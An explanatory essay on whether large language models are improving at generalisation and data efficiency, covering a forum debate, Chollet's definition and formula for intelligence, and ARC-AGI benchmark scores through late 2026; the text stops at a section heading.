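# Whether large language models are making progress on generalisation and data efficiency, and what threshold would show it

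## The claim that language models have made no progress

A large language model (LLM), such as those behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, is a neural network trained to predict text. Today's LLMs can do far more than those of 2020, but researchers and commentators disagree about what kind of improvement this is. Part of the disagreement concerns two abilities that many of them regard as central to general intelligence. Generalisation is the ability to perform well on cases that differ from those in training. Data efficiency is the ability to reach a given level of performance with little data. Some critics hold that LLMs have made no progress on either. Others reply that any measured gain, even a small one, refutes this claim.

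A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on a very large set of adjustable numbers, called weights. Pre-training, the first and largest training stage, mostly determines an LLM's weights. The model processes a very large body of text as tokens, units of about three quarters of an English word, and at each position it assigns a probability to every possible next token. The training procedure then adjusts the weights slightly to raise the probability of the actual next token. Developers usually train the model further to follow instructions and solve problems. After training, the weights stay fixed.

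A model with fixed weights can learn a task from its prompt, the text a user gives it, which is called in-context learning. For example, a user might type three words with their equivalents in an invented code, add a fourth word, and get the right code for it. Researchers compare models with each other, or with people, using benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a rule for scoring the answers.

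### Six unsolved problems

Yarrow Bouchard (2025) states the critics' claim bluntly in *Unsolved research problems on the road to AGI*, posted on 22 November on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site whose members often argue about how soon artificial general intelligence (AGI) will arrive. Bouchard defines AGI as a system that can think, plan, learn and solve problems as a human does, and as competently. Bouchard argues that building one requires solving six problems in basic research: hierarchical planning, continual learning, learning from video, data efficiency, generalisation and reliability. In an important sense, Bouchard writes, "LLMs have made no progress on any of these problems", although many people see them as a fundamental advance.

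Hierarchical planning means planning a task that has other tasks nested inside it. For example, making a sandwich includes getting bread, which includes walking to the kitchen. Continual learning would let a system keep learning after its release, whereas present systems stop when training ends. Bouchard argues that video is hard to learn from because a single pixel, unlike a word, carries no meaning, so a model has no natural unit to predict. Reliability matters in jobs where people get things right 99.999% of the time, because a system that is right 90% of the time is of little use there.

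On data efficiency, Bouchard's main example is AlphaStar, which the AI company DeepMind built to play the strategy game StarCraft II. AlphaStar began by imitating 971,000 recorded human games. At ten minutes a game, that comes to 18.5 years of continuous play. Bouchard estimates that this is three to four orders of magnitude more than a person needs to reach a comparable level, which implies that a person needs about 16 to 160 hours. To reach Grandmaster level, AlphaStar then played against itself for the equivalent of 60,000 years.

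The examples for generalisation are similar. One is whether an image classifier trained on 1,000 photographs of bananas could recognise a cartoon banana. Another involves MuZero, another DeepMind system, which can play 57 Atari games. Bouchard says it could not play a 58th, and uses this example to distinguish generalisation from the ability to do many things.

None of these systems is a language model. This leaves a gap in the argument, because "no progress" is a claim about change over time, and Bouchard gives no measurement of either ability in an LLM at any date. The omission is consistent with Bouchard's view that scientific progress may resist measurement and that a crude number can be worse than none. Bouchard thinks the best way to track progress toward AGI is still to look at the research and judge it, and concludes on that basis that AGI is very unlikely within the next five to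 ten years.

### The dispute over o3

Two days later a commenter, tobycrisford, replied that the "no progress" claim was probably overstated. OpenAI's o3 model had reached human-level performance on ARC-AGI-1, a benchmark of visual puzzles by the AI researcher François Chollet, and tobycrisford suggested that this was "at least some kind of progress" on generalisation and data efficiency. When asked why, tobycrisford said that Chollet had designed the benchmark to test general intelligence, and that each puzzle requires the solver to spot a pattern from only a couple of examples.

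The point about examples uses data efficiency in a different sense from Bouchard's. AlphaStar's 971,000 games were training data, whereas the couple of examples in an ARC puzzle are in the prompt, and a model that learns a rule from them is learning in context. A model may do that well and still have needed an enormous amount of training text. Neither writer makes this distinction explicitly, though tobycrisford came close later in the thread, conceding that critics may fairly call the result memorisation when a model needs masses of training data to solve a task.

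The two had argued about o3 before. In the comments on Zach Stein-Perlman's *o3* (2024), a forum post about the model's announcement, tobycrisford had called the ARC result "a huge update". Bouchard replied in May 2025 by citing Chollet's caution that passing ARC-AGI-1 shows "non-zero fluid intelligence" (roughly, some ability to work out an unfamiliar problem) but indicates rather little about how much. To tobycrisford, going from zero to something still seemed a very significant milestone. Bouchard agreed that it was one, "or at least it might be", but added that the large amount of computing o3 had used on each puzzle made the result less exciting. So six months before writing the "no progress" post, Bouchard was willing to consider that o3 had reached a milestone in something very close to generalisation.

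By November, Bouchard was arguing in the thread under *Unsolved research problems on the road to AGI* that AI systems had long contained a "mustard seed" of generalisation. AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go-playing system, made moves in 2016 that struck experts as creative. AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, would do much better than chance on a photograph of a dog in a party hat. A tiny amount of this ability after o3 would be potentially very exciting if AI had none before, but much less so if AI had a tiny amount all along.

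AlphaGo and AlexNet are good counterexamples to the idea that o3 took AI from having none of this ability to having some. They are much weaker evidence that the amount stayed the same, because an ability could have existed in 2012, grown many times over, and still been small in 2025.

In reply, tobycrisford made a similar objection. Much of what Bouchard said might be right, but it was still inconsistent with "no progress", whether the progress came before o3 or with it. tobycrisford wondered whether Bouchard meant that the seed was small enough to round to zero, but thought the phrase was "too bold" even then.

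There was also a positive argument that LLMs had become better at generalising. If they generalised only very weakly, they should fail ARC puzzles however much computing power they used. OpenAI's o3 made 1,024 attempts at each puzzle, but it then compared them and submitted one answer, usually the correct one, without being told which attempts were right. GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, would not have matched this with a trillion attempts. This is a thought experiment, but ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the benchmark, made the same judgement about a stronger model in *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub*, which says that nobody could have got these results by giving GPT-4 more computing power.

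In the last reply of this exchange, Bouchard conceded that AI systems can and do improve incrementally on data efficiency and generalisation. The best image classifiers of 2025 label photographs more accurately than those of 2015, and Bouchard accepts that this makes them more data-efficient. But Bouchard maintains that they are no closer to seeing as well as people or other mammals do, just as climbing a tree brings nobody closer to reaching the Moon. Bouchard also granted that almost any improvement in AI is an improvement in generalisation in "some very technical sense", since a system that can do something new has gone from zero to something, but wrote that counting it that way "misses the substantive point".

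Scores on the ARC tests have risen sharply since this exchange, so both sides were arguing from weaker results than those now available.

### Three meanings of "no progress"

By the end of the thread, Bouchard was defending a different claim from the one tobycrisford had attacked. "No progress" can mean that nothing has changed, that the change is too small to matter, or that the change does not lead toward general intelligence. Bouchard's words fit each reading at different points, and different evidence would count against each.

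Read literally, the original sentence means that nothing has changed. One reliable gain on one of the six problems is enough to refute it, and tobycrisford was right that o3 looks like such a gain. Bouchard later conceded as much in a remark about incremental improvement, but probably never held the literal view. In a May post, *OpenAI's o3 model scores 3% on the ARC-AGI-2 benchmark*, Bouchard (2025) went through several weaknesses of current models, including hierarchical planning, and found "a little bit of improvement on these things, but not much".

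That phrase, like several others, fits the view that the change is too small to matter. In its discussion of forecasting, the November post uses "minimal progress" instead of "no progress". When another commenter, Ben West, offered a bet about progress in AI video, Bouchard proposed betting instead on whether experts would say that LLMs had "non-trivially" made progress on learning from video. The mustard seed also fits this view, at least on tobycrisford's interpretation of it as a quantity that rounds to zero.

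Anyone who says that a change is too small should say how large it would have to be. Nobody in the November thread did. Bouchard had come closer in May, recommending scores on ARC-AGI-2, a harder successor to the first ARC-AGI benchmark, as the best measure of progress toward AGI that Bouchard knew of. At that time o3 scored 3% and the average person 60%. In January 2026 a commenter, Greg Colbourn, returned to the post and pointed out that the top score had reached 54%. Bouchard replied that this was still below 60%, that the puzzles were very simple, and that AI companies might be training their models on similar ones. The objection about training is serious, but it would have carried more weight had Bouchard raised it in May, when the scores were low and the benchmark looked like good evidence for the sceptical side. Bouchard had, however, said from the start that a high score would not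 make a system an AGI, and that only failure was conclusive.

The remaining possibility is that LLMs have changed, perhaps a lot, in a way that does not lead toward general intelligence. Bouchard holds this view, writing that many results in AI are "incredibly impressive" as science and technology but do not bring AI meaningfully nearer to general intelligence. Bouchard likewise did not deny that systems which predict video pixel by pixel had made incremental progress, but called the approach "ultimately forlorn". Asked what real progress would look like, Bouchard named V-JEPA 2, a video model from Meta, and said its benchmark scores mattered less than the technical ideas behind it and where further research might take them.

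A higher score, however large, cannot settle a claim of this kind, because the dispute is about what general intelligence requires and which lines of research lead there. On those questions, Bouchard mostly reports an assessment without arguing for it. If the test is whether there are new ideas, o3 arguably passes. ARC Prize credited o3's result to a change of architecture, contrasted that with the larger models and training sets of 2019 to 2023, and concluded that "further progress is about new ideas".

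o3 is an LLM on the usual definition, which includes models that developers have trained further to solve problems, and Bouchard treats it as one. A critic could object that o3 is more than an LLM, so its success doesn't count as a success for LLMs. One commenter on Stein-Perlman's post made a similar argument in December 2024, saying that o3 depended on a search procedure and an evaluator added to the language model.

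Bouchard's complaint about technicalities has some force. If every new skill counts as generalisation, then saying that LLMs have progressed on generalisation means only that they have improved. A definition strict enough to distinguish generalisation from other kinds of improvement would help. Bouchard informally defines generalisation as the ability to understand things that the training data does not represent well. Bouchard also noticed that Chollet's remark about o3 concerned fluid intelligence, a related notion that Chollet defines somewhat differently, so the two sides were not always arguing about the same ability.

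## What generalisation and fluid intelligence mean

The ARC puzzles rest on the definition of generalisation in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (Chollet, 2019), which is more careful than any in the forum thread. It addresses how different new cases have to be and who must not have encountered them, both of which are left open by saying only that a system copes with new cases.

### Degrees of generalisation

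Chollet distinguishes four degrees, according to how far the new situation lies from familiar ones.

| Degree | What the system can handle | Chollet's examples |
|---|---|---|
| None | Nothing uncertain, because the designer has covered every case in advance | A tic-tac-toe program that works through every position; a sorting algorithm with a proof that it is correct |
| Local ("robustness") | New cases of a familiar task, similar to many training examples | A classifier that tells cats from dogs in photographs it has not seen |
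| Broad ("flexibility") | A wide category of related tasks, including situations the creators could not foresee | A fully self-driving car; a robot that can make coffee in a stranger's kitchen |
| Extreme | Entirely new tasks that share only abstract features with earlier ones | People, and possibly other intelligent species |

In 2019 Chollet classed the neural networks of the time as capable of local generalisation, and thought that even the most advanced AI systems arguably fell short of broad generalisation. A classifier that improves from 90% to 99% accuracy on new photographs of cats and dogs has improved only at local generalisation. The boundaries between the levels are a matter of judgement. Chollet designed ARC to test broad generalisation, but acknowledged that he had no measure of how much of it the puzzles require.

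A situation can also be new to the system without being new to the people who built it. Suppose an engineer studies a set of images and writes rules for sorting them. When the program first runs, every image is new to it, but its rules already contain the engineer's knowledge of those images. Chollet calls success on cases new to the system "system-centric" generalisation, and success on cases new to both the system and its developers "developer-aware" generalisation.

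Chollet cares mostly about developer-aware generalisation, because people can do the generalising and hand the result to a machine. In the 1960s, a program called ANALOGY solved geometric puzzles like those in intelligence tests. In Chollet's view, the developers solve the problems in such cases, by working out the abstract form of the puzzle and writing the solution into the program.

### Intelligence as efficiency in acquiring skill

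A system can also gain skill without much generalisation by training on more data. Chollet's example is a lookup table that matches each new situation to the most similar one it has stored and repeats the response that worked there. With unlimited training data it could master any video game, but more data would never improve how it handles situations unlike those it has stored. Chollet saw something similar in OpenAI Five, which played the strategy game Dota 2. After 45,000 years' worth of play it beat top human players, but within days of its public release, non-champion players found ways to beat it reliably.

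Chollet therefore defines intelligence by what a system achieves relative to what it started with and what it had to go through. Roughly, the more new skill a system gets out of a given amount of priors and experience, the more intelligent it is, provided that the skills are valuable and the tasks involve uncertainty. Priors are whatever the system knows before it starts on a task. Schematically, each task contributes skill times generalisation, divided by priors plus experience. In slightly simplified notation, the full formula for reaching a set level of skill is:

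I = average over all tasks in the scope of [ ω × θ × Σ p(C) × GD / (P + E) ]

- I is the system's intelligence over a scope, which is a chosen set of tasks.
- ω is the weight of a task. It is a subjective choice, and it makes scores on different tasks comparable.
- θ is the level of skill that counts as solving the task.
- C is a curriculum, meaning one possible course of training that brings the system to that level, and p(C) is its probability. The sign Σ means adding up over all such curricula. If the system sometimes fails to reach the level, the probabilities sum to less than one and the total falls.
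- GD is generalisation difficulty, from 0 to 1.
- P stands for priors, from 0 to 1: the share of the solution that the starting system already contains.
- E is experience: the relevant new information that the system receives during training, relative to the information in the solution.

Chollet measures GD, P and E by the length of computer programs. H(x) is the length of the shortest program that produces x, and H(x | y) is the length of the shortest program that produces x when it can use y for free. Let S be the shortest program that solves the task, T the shortest program that performs perfectly on the training cases, and A the system before training. Then:

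GD = H(S | T, A) / H(S)

P = [H(S) − H(S | A)] / H(S)

Chollet calculates E by working out how much the new data at each training step could shorten the remaining path from the system to S, then adding up these amounts and dividing the total by H(S).

GD is high when the simplest rule that fits the training cases does poorly on the test cases. Chollet gives an example with labelled points on a line, where −0.75 is "false" and 0.15 is "true". The short rule "true if above zero" fits both points but fails on the next one, −0.1, which is also "true". A longer program that stores both points and copies the label of the nearer one labels −0.1 correctly.

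As an example with invented numbers, consider a single task with weight 1 and difficulty 0.5. Systems A and B both start with priors of 0.1 and always reach a score of 0.8, but A needs 10 examples and B needs 10,000. Suppose A's experience totals 0.4. Its intelligence on this task is then 0.8 × 0.5 / (0.1 + 0.4) = 0.8. B learns slowly, and information it fails to absorb counts again the next time it appears, so suppose its experience totals 4.9. Its intelligence is then 0.8 × 0.5 / (0.1 + 4.9) = 0.08.

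A comes out ten times as intelligent as B, although B needed a thousand times as many examples. The ratios differ because the formula measures experience by the information in the examples, not by their number. If B's last 9,990 examples had only repeated what it learned from the first 10, its experience would also be 0.4 and the two systems would score the same.

Chollet's measure treats what a language model learned in pre-training as part of its priors, because pre-training happens before the model meets a new task. Only the knowledge relevant to that task counts, so the amount of pre-training text makes almost no difference. The measure therefore doesn't capture data efficiency in Bouchard's sense, which concerns how much training data a system needs in total.

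The formula also leaves out computing power, so o3's 1,024 attempts at each puzzle would not lower its score. Chollet mentions that one could add efficiency in computation, time, energy and risk. In the thread under *Unsolved research problems on the road to AGI*, tobycrisford argued that it is harder to fault a model for heavy computation than for heavy use of data, because nobody really knows how much computation a person uses to solve a puzzle.

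The example uses invented numbers because nobody can calculate the real ones. No program can compute H, or even approximate it to within a fixed error (Gurevich, 2024, *On a measure of intelligence*). The result also depends on the programming language. A task with a difficulty of 1/100 in one language could have a difficulty of 1,000,001/1,000,100, or almost 1, in another. Gurevich concludes that the formalism serves more as motivation for Chollet's approach than as its basis.

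Chollet's practical advice still applies: he recommends comparing how efficiently systems learn only when they reach the same level of skill and start with similar knowledge. The newest ARC test replaces his formula with a count of the moves a player needs in an unfamiliar game. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Preview* (2025) explains that only a person's first run at a game counts, so that the comparison measures learning and not memory.

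### How fluid intelligence differs

The term "fluid intelligence" comes from psychology. Raymond Cattell's 1971 theory separates it from crystallised intelligence, which covers abilities people acquire through experience, such as reading and writing. Chollet built ARC to test only fluid intelligence, so its puzzles contain no words or pictures of real objects.

In Chollet's usage, a system generalises if it does well on new cases, and fluid intelligence concerns how it does so. In its analysis of o3, ARC Prize says that adapting to novelty requires a stock of reusable knowledge and the ability to recombine it into a new program for the task. Earlier language models had plenty of this knowledge, but they worked by "memorize, fetch, apply", which can produce any level of skill without fluid intelligence, given the right training data.

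A model can therefore generalise locally without having fluid intelligence. *ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) describes language models that answer without a reasoning stage in roughly this way, as able to retrieve patterns from their training data and interpolate between them, but unable to handle new kinds of task.

This weakens one of Bouchard's replies about o3. As Bouchard noticed, Chollet's remark was about fluid intelligence, but AlexNet's success with an odd photograph shows only local generalisation. AlphaGo is a better counterexample because it searches through possible moves as it plays, though it plays only Go.

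### Breadth, robustness and reliability

Breadth is the number of things a system can do. The system may have learned each of them separately, so breadth alone is no evidence of generalisation. Chollet argued that a benchmark combining many tasks still measures only skill at those tasks if developers know them all in advance.

Robustness means continuing to perform well when the input varies. Chollet uses the word as another name for local generalisation, so a robust system generalises, but not necessarily far. Reliability means how rarely a system fails, including on familiar cases. A sorting algorithm with a proof of correctness never fails, though it does not generalise at all. A person learning a strange new game makes many mistakes while generalising a great deal.

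### Hard cases

Correctly classifying the dog in a party hat is fairly easy, and it is an example of local generalisation. The hat may be new to both the developers and the classifier, but the classifier was trained for this task, which is to pick a label from a fixed list.

The example of MuZero and the 58th Atari game is less simple, because "MuZero" refers to both a learning procedure and the finished players it produces. Chollet's framework separates the two and attributes intelligence only to the learning procedure. A finished player would presumably fail at a game it had never trained on, as Bouchard says, but the learning procedure could presumably master that game too, given enough practice. Bouchard does not address how much practice it would need, which is the informative question.

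Chollet proposed such a test, in which developers train a system on one game and an independent examiner then measures how much experience it needs to reach a set level on variants the developers have never seen. For Dota 2, the variants could be other games of the same genre or characters the system has never played. A strong human player can play well with a new character on the first attempt.

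In a comment under the "no progress" post, Bouchard cited a fall in object recognition from 99.6% to 67.1% when objects appear in unusual positions, such as a folding chair upside down. The figures come from *A comparison between humans and AI at recognizing objects in unusual poses* (Ollikka, Abbas and colleagues, 2024), which tested five vision networks and a group of people on 147 images of 3D models, upright or rotated, covering 51 kinds of object. Each image came with a choice of two labels. People with unlimited time scored 98.9% on the rotated objects.

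Guessing would score 50% on this test, so 67.1% is worse than it sounds. But the researchers chose 45 of the 96 rotated images because another network, EfficientNet, had failed on them. On the 51 that EfficientNet had got right, the five networks averaged 80.0%, still far below people. Abbas and Deny's earlier *Progress and limitations of deep networks to recognize objects in unusual poses* (2022) found the same weakness, with accuracy falling by between 14.5% and 45.5% depending on the network.

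The failure is real, but the five networks were not language models. Ollikka and colleagues also tested several language models that accept images. On rotated objects, Claude 3 Opus scored 45.8%, GPT-4o 84.8% and Gemini 1.5 Flash 97.7%, almost level with people. The researchers warn that Gemini may have been trained on more images of rotated objects, or even on the test objects themselves, which were available online. Either way, the 67.1% figure cannot support a claim about language models in general.

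The result also shows a gap in Chollet's scale. Naming an upside-down chair falls somewhere between local and broad generalisation, because the task is familiar but the image is not much like the training examples. People have an advantage because they have seen chairs from many angles. They also seem to need time, because their accuracy on rotated objects dropped to 69.8% when an image appeared for only 40 milliseconds.

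The last case is a model that has practised on thousands of machine-made puzzles before being tested on a "new" one. *ARC-AGI-3* describes a method in which a model invents puzzles, solves them, checks the solutions, trains on the successful reasoning, and repeats the process, possibly millions of times. The test puzzle may then be new to the model and its developers, yet closely resemble many of the practice puzzles. On Chollet's scale, solving it is local generalisation, though the same puzzle would require much more of a system that had not practised.

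In the formula, this kind of practice lowers intelligence in two ways, because it raises priors and reduces the remaining generalisation difficulty. Suppose system C also reaches 0.8 after 10 examples, but starts with priors of 0.9, which leaves a difficulty of 0.05 and an experience of 0.1. Its intelligence on the task is 0.8 × 0.05 / (0.9 + 0.1) = 0.04, half that of slow-learning B. Someone who saw only the scores and the number of examples would think C was as intelligent as A.

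Two entries in a 2025 competition come close to these extremes. *ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026) reports that the winning team, NVARC, made heavy use of machine-made puzzles and scored 24% on ARC-AGI-2. The other entry, CompressARC, trained a tiny network from scratch on each puzzle, using only that puzzle as data, and scored 4%. CompressARC used far less data, but these figures don't show that it is the more intelligent system, because the two did not reach the same level of skill.

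### A question of degree and scope

As tobycrisford pointed out in the November thread, a model must generalise to some extent to write a coherent response that does not appear word for word in its training data. Even Chollet's lookup table generalises slightly. So nobody can reasonably deny that language models generalise to some extent, and showing that they do proves very little.

People can disagree about how far models generalise and over what range of tasks. Chollet treats general intelligence as a spectrum, always relative to a particular scope. A model might handle unforeseen problems in programming but not in a kitchen. Progress could mean handling less familiar cases, handling a wider range of tasks, or needing less knowledge and experience to do equally well.

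### Whether efficiency belongs in the definition

Many people would call a system intelligent if it could solve problems that nobody had solved before, however much data it needed. Under Chollet's definition, it could score low. Gurevich doubts that the everyday notion of intelligence, which is broad and untidy, reduces to efficiency in acquiring skills. When he asked the computer scientist Leslie Valiant about Chollet's definition, Valiant wanted to know what real-world phenomenon it corresponds to.

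Chollet does not present it as the "one true" definition and says that it leaves out some facets of intelligence. The practical argument for including efficiency is that, without it, a lookup table with enough stored games would rank equal to a person who had learned the game in an afternoon, and the ranking would not indicate how well either would do at a different game. Gurevich accepts that acquiring skills efficiently is at least a manifestation of intelligence.

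That is a good reason to measure efficiency, but it does not show that an inefficient learner cannot generalise. A model might need far more text than any person could read and still learn to handle a wide range of unforeseen tasks. Bouchard lists data efficiency and generalisation as separate problems, which is better for judging whether language models have made progress on either.

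## Scores on the ARC-AGI reasoning tests, 2020 to 2026

Nobody can calculate the quantities in Chollet's formula, but models can be scored on the three ARC-AGI tests, which he and the ARC Prize Foundation designed with the same ideas in mind. Language models began close to zero on each test. ARC Prize's *Results*, a running list, shows that by November 2026 OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had reached 98.5% on the first test, 95.8% on the second and 100% on the third. The third score depends heavily on how ARC Prize runs the test.

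### What a solver sees

An ARC-AGI-1 puzzle consists of pairs of coloured grids, each with up to 30 cells on a side and up to ten colours. In every pair, the same unstated rule turns the first grid into the second. The solver sees a few complete pairs, then is given a new first grid and has to produce the second.

In a simple puzzle of this style, the first pair might have a black input grid containing a green square outline and a loose green line. In the output grid, the inside of the square is yellow and the line is unchanged. The second pair has two irregular green outlines. One fills with yellow, but the other has a gap in its edge and stays black inside. The rule is to fill every closed outline with yellow, which requires a grasp of inside and outside. The test grid is larger and contains five outlines, two of them broken, and the solver has to get the colour of every cell right.

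ARC-AGI-2, released in March 2025, has the same format as the first test but harder rules. A puzzle may require several steps in order, or use one shape as a symbol for what to do with another. According to the paper *ARC-AGI-3*, people need about 30 seconds for an average puzzle from the first test and about 300 seconds for one from the second.

ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, replaces the puzzles with short video games. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours and can use up to seven actions: five keys, an undo key and a click on any cell. Nobody explains the goal or what the keys do. Nothing moves until the player acts, so quick reactions don't help. Each game has several levels. The first is easy and introduces the controls, and later levels combine what the player has learned.

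One of the games, tu93, is a maze with guards and moving patrols. A new player sees coloured cells and has to find out by experiment which of them to steer, what blocks the way, what the guards do and what ends the level. Nine of the 13 people who tried it finished all nine levels. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* describes how the model played tu93 in a setup that let it write and run code. It first wrote a program for finding its way through the maze, then added programs for combat, for predicting the patrols and for checking its predictions against the screen.

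### Task sets and human baselines

ARC Prize publishes some tasks from each test and keeps the others hidden. Developers can raise their scores on the public tasks by training on them or by adjusting a system until it solves them. To demonstrate the problem, ARC Prize released a program that scores 100% on the public ARC-AGI-3 games by replaying recorded human moves.

The hidden tasks form two sets. ARC Prize tests commercial models on the semi-private set. These models run on their makers' computers, so ARC Prize has to send the tasks there. Its testing policy requires the companies to agree not to keep the tasks, but ARC Prize acknowledges that some may leak over time. The private set is for a yearly contest on the website Kaggle, where entries run offline on limited hardware.

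ARC-AGI-3 has 25 public games, 55 semi-private ones and 55 private ones. ARC Prize has given conflicting accounts of which are harder. The ARC-AGI-3 paper calls the hidden games significantly more difficult, but ARC Prize says in its current testing policy that it expects models to score higher on the semi-private games than on the public ones. In July 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.3% on the public games and 7.8% on the semi-private ones, which is consistent with the paper's account.

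More than 400 people without special training tried the ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, and Chollet and colleagues report that two to ten people attempted each one. For ARC-AGI-3, ARC Prize tested members of the public at a centre in San Francisco. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* gives their number as 458, the paper gives 486, and the later post on Astra gives about 500. Participants earned $115 to $140 for a 90-minute session, plus $5 for each game they completed. They could play each game only once, with a soft limit of 20 minutes.

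About ten people tried each game, and ARC Prize kept the game only if at least two of them finished every level. This is the basis for its statement that people can solve 100% of the games. Individuals do much less well. On the public games, people finished in 145 of 342 attempts (42%), and on the game bp35 in only two of 14. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates from the game logs that the average tester scored 48% on the public set. A model that scores 60% may therefore be doing better than a typical person, although the official human reference is 100%.

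### Results on the first two tests

Most of the scores in the table below come from ARC Prize, including those in its *Claude Opus 5* (2026). The 3% for o3 is the figure Bouchard cited in May 2025. Poetiq is a start-up that builds software around other companies' models. IntuitionLabs reports its 54% score, and The Decoder's *The ARC benchmark's fall marks another casualty of relentless AI optimization* (2025) reports its 75% score. The 2026 contest result, announced on 4 December, is from Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*.

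| Date | System | Test and task set | Score | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | GPT-3 | ARC-AGI-1 | 0% | — |
| 2024 | GPT-4o | ARC-AGI-1 | 5% | — |
| December 2024 | o3 | ARC-AGI-1, semi-private | 75.7% | Within a $10,000 limit |
| December 2024 | o3 with more computing | ARC-AGI-1, semi-private | 87.5% | 172 times the computing |
| November 2026 | GPT-6.2 Astra | ARC-AGI-1 | 98.5% | — |
| May 2025 | o3 | ARC-AGI-2 | 3% | — |
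| November 2025 | NVARC, contest winner | ARC-AGI-2, private | 24% | $0.20 per puzzle |
| December 2025 | Poetiq | ARC-AGI-2 | 54% | — |
| December 2025 | Poetiq with GPT-5.2 | ARC-AGI-2, public | 75% | Under $8 per puzzle |
| July 2026 | Claude Opus 5 | ARC-AGI-2, semi-private | 90.4% | — |
| November 2026 | GPT-6.2 Astra | ARC-AGI-2 | 95.8% | — |
| December 2026 | Fields Model, contest winner | ARC-AGI-2, private | 91.25% | — |

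For four years, making language models larger barely raised scores on ARC-AGI-1, while other methods did better. The winner of a 2020 contest solved about 20% of the private puzzles by searching through combinations of hand-written operations. In 2024, contest entries reached 53.5% with test-time training, or adjusting a model's weights during the test.

Then o3 scored far higher than both. OpenAI had trained the tested version on the public puzzles. ARC Prize notes that OpenAI later confirmed the o3 it released was a different version. The 75.7% on the first test and the 3% on the second may therefore come from different systems.

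Scores on ARC-AGI-2 rose much faster, with the best going from 3% in May 2025 to 90.4% in July 2026. Contest entries were well behind commercial models at the end of 2025, but a year later they had nearly caught up, even though they were tested on hidden puzzles and used much less computing power. Four teams passed 85%, the threshold for the grand prize. The winner was Fields Model, entered by Yi-Chia Chen.

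*No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes another leading entry, which scored 87.22% on the contest's public leaderboard. It runs a compressed version of an open-source language model on four graphics processors for up to twelve hours. Several copies of the model write and test programs that might express a puzzle's rule, and a further stage inspects and revises the answers. Faisal reports that a far smaller network, with 76 million weights and trained from scratch, scored 35.69% on the same leaderboard.

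Both tests are now close to saturated, meaning they no longer separate the best systems. On ARC-AGI-1, GPT-6.2 Astra, Claude Fable 5.2 and three versions of Google's Gemini 4 all score 98.5%.

### How ARC-AGI-3 counts moves

The first two tests count correct answers. ARC-AGI-3 also counts moves, because a player who tries everything may eventually win without understanding the game. Only actions that affect the game count as moves, so a model can reason for as long as it likes between them. For each completed level:

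level score = (moves in the human baseline / moves the model made)²

If the human baseline is 10 moves, a model that also takes 10 scores 100%, one that takes 12 scores 69%, and one that takes 20 scores 25%. A model that took 100 moves would score 1%, but in official runs ARC Prize stops a model at five times the baseline, where the score is 4%. ARC Prize squares the ratio of human moves to model moves because otherwise a model could take twice as many moves as a person and still score 50%, which it considered too generous.

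A model that beats the baseline can earn up to 115% on a level, which makes up for a slightly slow level elsewhere in the same game. (The paper's formula caps the ratio at 1.15 before squaring it, which would allow 132%, but the text gives 115% as the limit.)

Later levels carry more weight. In a game with five levels, the first is worth 1/15 of the score and the fifth 5/15. If a model finishes the first three levels with twice the human number of moves and then gets stuck, its score for the game is 0.25 × (1 + 2 + 3) / 15, or 10%. A game's score cannot exceed the combined weight of the completed levels, so a model that fails only the fifth level gets at most 67%, however few moves it makes. The overall score is the average across games.

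The human baseline has changed since the launch. In March 2026 it was the second-best player's result on each level. By 20 April, the date of a revised version of the paper, ARC Prize had switched to the median player among those who completed the level and raised the limit on a level's score from 100% to 115%. It had found at least one level where an unlucky early choice made it impossible to finish in the lowest number of moves, so the second-best result partly reflected luck.

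The effect on a single level can be large. If five people finish a level in 20, 24, 30, 45 and 60 moves, the old baseline is 24 and the new one is 30. A model that takes 30 moves would have scored 64% under the old rule and scores 100% under the new one. Across the whole test, ARC Prize found that the two changes together added about half a percentage point.

### ARC-AGI-3 scores during 2026

The score also depends on the harness, the software around a model during a test. ARC Prize's Standard harness is minimal and the same for every model. Its Provider Adapter harness, introduced with the Astra results in September, uses memory features that the model's maker designed.

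| Date | Model | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.5% | — |
| Mid-2026 | Claude Opus 4.8 | 1.5%, over $10,000 | — |
| July 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | — |
| July 2026 | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% | — |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7%, $26,098 | 99.9%, $18,817 |
| October 2026 | Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | 97.7% |
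| November 2026 | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |

Where ARC Prize names the set, these scores are on the semi-private games. The October and November figures for the Standard harness are from Faisal. The Provider Adapter figure for Claude Fable 5.2 is inferred. ARC Prize lists 97.7% without naming the harness, but its listed scores for the other two late models match their Provider Adapter results.

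The March scores are roughly comparable with the 62.7% from September, but not with the 99.9%. Half a percentage point equalled the best model's entire score in March, so the new baseline matters when comparing the earliest results. The change may also affect strong models more than ARC Prize's estimate suggests, because a model that finishes few levels gains little from an easier baseline. But even if the old rule had halved Astra's 62.7%, the result would still have been more than 60 times the best score in March.

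The prompt and the spending per run also changed during the year. *Anthropic Opus 4.8 is new SOTA on ARC-AGI-3, Score* mentions that ARC Prize reworded its standard prompt to explicitly invite models to carry notes forward. This was a small change, because the March prompt had already said that the model's whole reply would carry over to the next turn. The spending may matter more. ARC Prize's policy limits a run to $10,000, and Opus 4.8 went slightly over, but every published Astra run cost between $17,332 and $49,791. Some earlier models might have scored higher with as much money, though probably not by enough to explain the rise.

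The rise has been limited to the strongest models. In October 2026, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, a Chinese model, scored 78.1% on ARC-AGI-2 and 5.8% on ARC-AGI-3. Inkling 2 Small, released in November by the American company Thinking Machines, scored 81.7% and 2.6%. Doing well on the harder static puzzles of ARC-AGI-2 evidently doesn't guarantee much success in the games of ARC-AGI-3.

### Why one model can score 62.7% or 99.9%

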